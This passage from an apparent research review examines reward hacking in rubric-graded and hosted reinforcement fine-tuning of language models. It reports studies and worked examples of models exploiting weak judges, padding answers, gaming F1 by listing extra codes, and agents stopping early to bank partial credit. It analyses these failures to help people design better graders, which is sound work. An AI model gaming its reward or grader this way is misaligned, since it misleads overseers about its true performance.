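Suppose 2% of a model's answers use a trick that adds 0.2 to the score without making them better. In an evaluation, the trick raises the average by 0.004, too little to notice. In training, those answers get higher rewards than the others, so the model produces more of them until most answers use the trick. A rubric can therefore be accurate enough to compare models and still be a bad reward.

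Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often reward hacking occurred. They trained models on medical and science questions using generated rubrics, with either a weak or a strong language model as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

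With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, all three checkers rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine at first and 65% later. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450, while its reward kept rising. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both training and testing, so some of the gains in their comparison may also be credit that a better judge would not give.

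Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer had only implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the answer covered the topic but not the precise claim.

The proportions were nearly the same for both judges. These figures suggest that a physician who writes "recommends rest and warns about fever" should split it into two criteria, although a human colleague would understand that both are necessary. Random disagreement between human markers mostly slows learning, as the noise example by Gao and colleagues suggests, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake that a judge makes every time.

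A stronger judge did not solve the problem. Strong judges that saw the rubric preferred the trained model, while those that did not preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, so an answer could gain by including more and lost nothing for padding or for errors that no criterion covered. Experts who list only what a good answer should contain would leave the same gap, but experts did not write these rubrics, so the experiment can't show how often they would do this.

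In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained models for clinical consultations on a reward that summed the points for each criterion. Coverage of the relevant content rose by 5 points, but appropriateness, measured on criteria outside the reward, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. This happened with both model sizes and in every repetition. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

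Adding up points also makes weights hard to choose. In one of their methods, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one essential criterion, that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, plus two important and two optional ones. An answer that meets the essential criterion and one important one scores 1.7, but an answer that meets every criterion except the essential one scores 2.0.

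To make the ambulance compulsory, the physician would have to give it more weight than all the other criteria combined. In this example that means more than 2.0, and she would have to raise the weight each time she added a criterion. HealthBench's scale stops at 10, so three criteria worth 4 points each outweigh the most important one. Even if a physician gives the ambulance 10 points to show that it matters most, the model can still earn a higher reward by leaving it out and meeting the other three.

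## Reports from hosted services: customers as authors of graders

Some technology companies sell reinforcement fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer writes the grader, and the company runs the training. Anyone with an account can therefore write a reward function for a language model, even if they have never studied reinforcement learning.

### What the customer does

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes five steps:

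1. Write a grader that gives every answer a number.
2. Upload a set of prompts and a second set for validation.
3. Start the training job.
4. Watch the scores, test intermediate versions of the model, and revise the prompts or the grader if necessary.
5. Use the finished model like any other.

During the job, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the service adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The customer doesn't see the learning algorithm and can leave most settings at their defaults. The fourth step makes this the trial-and-error loop that Knox described, with the customer as the designer.

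Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes text graders that check for an exact match with a stored answer or measure similarity to it, and code graders written as short Python programs. Customers can also combine several graders with a formula, such as an average.

Amazon offers reinforcement fine-tuning in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*, customers can write the reward function as code or as instructions to a model that acts as judge, and can start from one of seven templates. They can also train on logs of requests they have already sent to a model, so they don't need to collect prompts or write reference answers. Without reference answers, everything the model learns about quality comes from the reward function.

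While the job runs, the customer sees two main curves, one for the average score on the training prompts and one for the validation prompts. Microsoft's service pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then use the latest version of the model or continue with no further limit.

### Which services remain open

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to the company's list of retirements, organisations that had never used fine-tuning have been unable to start a job since 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, the same has applied to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Nobody will be able to start a job after 6 January 2027.

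In practice, reinforcement fine-tuning may end earlier. OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini as the only model that supports it, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. Unless OpenAI adds another model, customers who still have permission to train will then have no model to use. In a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned model would be wasted once its base model was gone.

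| Service | Model to train | Access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini | Recent customers only, no new jobs after 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini | New customers until 16 October 2026, existing ones until at least 16 April 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models | Open since December 2025 |

The dates for o4-mini at Microsoft come from Microsoft's June 2026 retirement schedule. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that access to GPT-5 training requires approval. Amazon's launch date comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025). AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* covers models other than Amazon's own, for which customers write the reward in code. Smaller companies offer similar services. For example, Seekr's *Reinforcement tuning* describes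 training with one or more graders that compare answers with a reference.

### The expertise that providers ask for

Amazon's announcement makes the broadest promise, that the service is for "everyday developers" and doesn't require deep expertise in machine learning. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) assumes a little more knowledge. It is for developers and machine-learning practitioners who know the company's programming interface and have a basic understanding of the method. OpenAI's main guide explains reinforcement learning in two paragraphs for readers new to it.

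OpenAI tells customers to check that qualified experts, working independently with only the information the model has, reach the same answers, and to rewrite the task if they don't. By that standard, many of the medical judgements in HealthBench would be poor candidates for reinforcement fine-tuning, since physicians often disagreed on them. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* also recommends that experts agree on the labelling scheme for tasks such as medical coding before anyone trains on it.

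So providers mostly assume that a developer will write the grader and experts will decide what counts as correct. A physician could do both by writing instructions in ordinary English for a model grader, the easiest kind for a domain expert to write. But Microsoft (2026), in an April update, advises customers to use text comparisons or code by default, because these are faster, cheaper and more reproducible, and to use model graders only when those won't work.

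Experienced users also have to experiment. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes the documentation as reasonable but provides the full example its writer had wanted, showing which unusual features worked.

### Half marks for a wrong label

OpenAI's guide includes a complete grader. A fictional company called Copernicus wants a model to answer questions about its security policy. The model must return a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A text comparison gives the label 0 or 1. GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the policy and a reference answer. The reward is

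0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation

An answer with the wrong label can therefore earn half the reward. The judge can't check whether the label and the explanation contradict each other, because its instructions contain neither the label nor the question. For example, the policy doesn't cover encrypting data in transit, so a question about that should be labeled "needs review". A model could answer "yes", explain that someone needs to check, and get 0.5. Software that read only the label would then tell a client that the data is encrypted.

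The customer can fix this by changing the formula to label × (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation):

| Answer | OpenAI's formula | Changed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, perfect explanation | 1 | 1 |
| Right label, worthless explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong label, perfect explanation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong label, half-right explanation | 0.25 | 0 |

Under both formulas the best answer has the right label and a perfect explanation, so the original grader is not invalid in the strict sense. But with the original grader, a model can raise its score a lot without improving its labels. If half the labels are right at the start and the explanations average 0.3, the average reward is 0.40. If training then raises the explanation average to 0.9 and leaves the labels unchanged, the reward rises to 0.70. OpenAI also publishes a separate curve for each part of a combined grader, and a customer who looked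 at those would see that the label curve was flat.

The instructions to the judge also tell it to give 0.5 to the claim that Copernicus encrypts data in transit and 0 to the claim that it doesn't, although the policy supports neither. This is questionable because a false assurance is probably the more dangerous mistake for a company that answers clients' security questions.

The sample training data has a more basic fault. Each prompt contains only a question, such as "Do you have a dedicated security team?", and only the judge is given the policy. An expert who saw the same prompt could not answer, so the example fails OpenAI's own test for a suitable task. A model trained on it could still get high scores by making plausible claims about a company it knows nothing about. OpenAI says that the data is only for illustration, and a careful customer would add the policy to the prompt. But a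 customer who copied the example would see no error, because the grader would return a valid score for every answer.

OpenAI doesn't report training a model on this grader, so these faults are theoretical. They are still informative because the people who wrote the example know the service well and the grader is only a page long.

### Partial credit

The laboratory studies did not use hosted services, so any claim about which of their findings apply to graders is an inference. The most common error among the RL specialists whom Booth and colleagues watched was to rank states without adding up the total reward. That error mostly disappears when each finished answer gets one score.

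However, customers still have a reason to shape rewards. OpenAI warns that a model which never succeeds at a task can't learn it by this method, and tells customers to prefer a smooth score to a pass/fail one. OpenAI's page on graders also suggests giving partial credit, and Microsoft warns that overly sparse rewards give weak learning signals. Customers therefore face the choice between sparse and dense rewards, under other names.

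When the only action is to write an answer and the episode then ends, a potential-based bonus is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The shaping theorem therefore doesn't cover any partial credit that a customer uses to distinguish one answer from another.

Such a change is harmless if the model knows the right answer and no incomplete answer scores as high as a complete one. When the model is unsure, partial credit can change the best behaviour. For extracting facts such as medical codes, OpenAI recommends continuous scores such as F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct (precision) with the share of correct items that are listed (recall):

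F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a patient's record should get one code, and the model thinks code A is right with probability p and code B with probability 1 − p. If it lists only A, its expected score is p. If it lists both, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.67 whichever code is right. The model therefore does better by listing both whenever p is below two-thirds, and hospital staff would find a false code on every such record. A physician writing this grader would have to think about guessing rather than medicine to notice the problem. Pass/fail grading would give an expected score of p for listing only A and 0 for listing both, but the model would learn less from it when records have many codes.

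### Agents that take several steps

Total scores also matter when a customer trains an agent that uses tools. Microsoft has offered this kind of training with GPT-5 since December 2025. Its April guide recommends giving partial credit for the outcome, the use of tools and safety, to protect against agents that exploit the grader. How much this protects depends on the weight given to each component.

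A hypothetical agent has to look up a customer's record and then correct it. The grader gives 0.6 for a correct outcome, 0.2 for looking up the record first and 0.2 for causing no damage. An agent that stops after the lookup always gets 0.4. One that goes on to edit gets 1.0 if it succeeds and 0.2 if it fails and does damage. If every failed edit does damage and the agent succeeds at a rate of p, its average is 0.2 + 0.8p, which is more than 0.4 only if p is above 0.25. Below that rate, the agent scores higher by stopping, like the parked car in the driving rewards. If the lookup and the absence of damage were conditions for getting any reward, stopping would score zero.

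Microsoft also advises customers to "explicitly require" important intermediate steps, such as a lookup before a change. If a grader adds points for each lookup, however, the agent could repeat lookups to collect points, much as the bicycle rode in circles. A customer can avoid this by having the grader check once, at the end, whether a lookup happened.

### Overfitting without choosing an algorithm

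Specialists in the gridworld could tune a reward to the learning algorithm they had chosen. Hosted customers can't choose the algorithm, so they avoid that kind of overfitting as long as they stay with one provider. They can still overfit a grader to one base model, one set of prompts or one judge.

The retirement of o4-mini makes the first of these a practical problem. A customer who moves a grader from OpenAI's service to Amazon's will be using it with a different base model and possibly a different algorithm. In simulations by Booth and colleagues, the ranking of rewards under one algorithm was a poor guide to their ranking under another, though nobody knows whether graders for language models are as fragile. The judge can change too. OpenAI's example uses a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which the company plans to shut down on 14 January 2027. A new judge with the same instructions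 will score some answers differently, so replacing the judge changes the reward function.

Microsoft also advises customers to test the set-up and grader on o4-mini, then move to larger models when the reward and training "look healthy". For the judge, it recommends starting with the cheapest model, GPT-4.1-nano, and using GPT-4.1 for production. This saves money, but Pan and colleagues found sudden failures with larger networks, so a healthy pilot is weak evidence about the full run. The cheaper judge may also be easier to fool, as the weaker judge was in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Microsoft's advice to change one thing at a time at least lets the customer see which change caused a problem.

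Small prompt sets may be the most common source of trouble, because providers encourage them. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred prompts, and Microsoft with 10 to 100. If a situation comes up in 1% of real requests, a random sample of 10 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance. When the sample misses it, a grader that fails only in that situation will pass every test, just as the specialists' rewards worked until the food and water were far apart. Amazon's option of training on logged requests helps, since the logs contain requests the customer would not have thought of.

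### Conditions that the grader omits

Forgotten side conditions carry over in full, because a grader scores only what its author put in it. Microsoft's documentation contains a good example of how easily one can slip away. The model has to replace the question marks in "1 ? 2 ? 3 ? 4 ? 5 ? 6 ? 7 ? 8 ? 9 = 100" with arithmetic signs, and the data includes one solution:

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9 = 100

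The puzzle has other solutions, such as 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9. A customer who compared answers with the text of the stored solution would mark that one wrong. Code that calculated the left side and checked that it equalled 100 would accept every solution, but it would also accept "100 = 100". The code also has to check that the digits 1 to 9 appear once each and in order, a condition so obvious that she might not think to write it down.

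Text comparisons have similar gaps. One of the operations in Microsoft's list passes any answer that contains the reference, so a model asked for the capital of France could pass by naming ten cities including Paris. Similarity scores based on shared words can miss a reversal of meaning. If the reference is "The contract does not allow early termination" and the model leaves out only "not", a lawyer would give the answer zero, but its F1 is 0.92 because it contains six of the seven words and no others.

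Providers run some checks themselves and recommend others. OpenAI tests each finished model on 13 categories of harmful content and blocks it if too many answers fail. AWS's *RFT evaluation* tells customers to check whether training has made the model less factual, more verbose or worse at other tasks. But the evaluation it describes uses reward functions that the customer writes, so it can miss the same things the grader missed.

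### Curves from the customer's own grader

Both curves on the customer's screen come from her grader. Unlike the specialists in the gridworld study, she has no graph of the true score unless she builds a separate measure of it.

The providers' advice about these curves varies in quality. Amazon's announcement says that the metrics help show whether the reward function is "effectively guiding the learning process", but a curve of the grader's own scores can't show whether the grader rewards the right thing. Microsoft's documentation says that if the training and validation curves diverge, the model may be exploiting the grader. A gap between them is a good sign that the model has memorised its training prompts, but a trick that works on every prompt, such as naming ten cities, raises both curves together, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

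Microsoft's April guide gives a better test, which is whether scores improve while the visible quality of answers gets worse. It also recommends deterministic graders so that improvements don't come from noise in the grading. But a deterministic grader also repeats its mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them.

OpenAI warns customers that a model may have overfitted or learned to "reward hack" the grader, and tells them to inspect its answers before using it. However, the service keeps the three intermediate versions with the highest validation scores and deletes the others. If the model over-optimises the grader, as models did with the proxies of Gao and colleagues, the three it keeps come from after the peak in true quality, and the better ones are lost. A customer can guard against this by pausing the job early, since each pause also saves a version.

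The curves can also be based on few answers. OpenAI publishes metrics from a real job halfway through training, with an average reward of 0.42 on the training prompts and 0.675 on the validation prompts. The token counts in the same record imply that the validation average comes from only 20 answers. With scores between 0 and 1, that average can have a standard error of about 0.1, so a small difference between two versions may be due to chance.

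After training, the customer usually tries a few prompts. Amazon suggests comparing the trained model with the base model on sample prompts in its test window. Experiments by Solomon and colleagues suggest that this comparison works well only if the prompts are revealing.

### Published accounts of graders that failed

The most useful evidence would be reports of models satisfying a grader without doing the task, including who wrote the grader, what it left out, how someone noticed and what changed. The warnings on providers' pages come closest, but they omit most of these details.

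Microsoft describes an agent that decides when to escalate a problem to a person. If its only tool is one that triggers an escalation, it can't check whether the recipient is available and never learns when escalating is appropriate. Adding a tool for checking availability fixes this. Because the fault is in the agent's environment, a customer who looked only at the scores might spend weeks editing the grader unnecessarily. Many of the practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed had similar trouble locating the fault when performance levelled off.

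Microsoft also warns that agents may call a tool with the wrong meaning but in a format that passes the grader's pattern check. It recommends testing on varied real inputs and giving credit for more than the format. It mentions customers' typing errors too, such as a grader that looks for a field called "capital" when the field in the data is named "reference_answer". The job may then "fail silently or score incorrectly". Such mistakes have nothing to do with reinforcement learning, and an engineer would probably find them sooner than a physician. Microsoft probably collected these warnings from real jobs, but it names no customer and doesn't say who wrote the graders.

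When providers name customers, they report successes. Microsoft says DraftWise, which makes software for lawyers, used the method on OpenAI's reasoning models. Amazon says the method improves accuracy by 66% on average over base models, but doesn't list the tasks, the graders or who wrote the graders. OpenAI's page of use cases lists eight projects by early users. Four are in medicine, law or tax, and the others include chip design, programming and content moderation. Every project has a heading for results and four have one for the grader, but none has a heading for earlier versions of the grader.

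Such a collection can't give a failure rate, because a customer whose model learned to cheat has little reason to publicise it, and the provider has less. The customers who write these graders are also unlikely to be typical domain experts. The documentation is written for developers, and someone who can write a working Python grader for a chip-design task is probably an engineer. These accounts are therefore better evidence of what is possible with a good grader than of what a lawyer would write alone.

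### The expert and the reward writer in one person

To test whether domain experts write worse graders than RL specialists, researchers would have to give both groups the same task on the same service, train a model on each person's grader, and have other experts judge the answers without knowing which grader was used. Gunjal and colleagues came closest by training models on physicians' rubrics. But the physicians wrote those rubrics to evaluate answers, none of them saw a reward curve or revised a grader after training, and a language model judged the results.

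Cost is one obstacle to a better experiment. Booth and colleagues could let each specialist train several agents in an hour because each agent took only minutes. If 30 people each trained three models, and each job reached the $5,000 at which Microsoft's service pauses a job, the training would cost $450,000. Smaller jobs would be much cheaper, but the models would have less time to learn to exploit faults in the graders.

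Hosted services can also leave one person to do work that was divided in earlier experiments. In the experiments by Muslimani and colleagues, one person ranked the landings and other people, who had training in reinforcement learning, adjusted the weights. In the rubric experiments, experts wrote criteria and researchers decided how to turn them into a reward. A hosted customer who works alone has to decide which answers are good and predict what a model will do when it is trained to score highly.

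A customer who writes her own grader already knows the side conditions, so she does not have to explain to an engineer why citing an overturned judgment makes a legal answer worthless. But nobody else looks at the grader. If she also judges the answers, she may read them with the same assumptions she had when she wrote it. A separate judge may object to an answer that the grader scored highly, which reveals a missing condition.

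Providers could separate the roles again. Microsoft took a step in that direction with *Frontier Tuning* (2026), a private preview launched in June in which its engineers work with the customer. For customers who work alone, OpenAI recommends testing a model grader on a range of answers before training, to check that its scores are stable and match the customer's preferences. An expert can do this without knowing any reinforcement learning, by ranking a dozen answers and comparing her order with the grader's. She would have to repeat the test with answers from the trained model, because training selects for answers that the grader scores highly.
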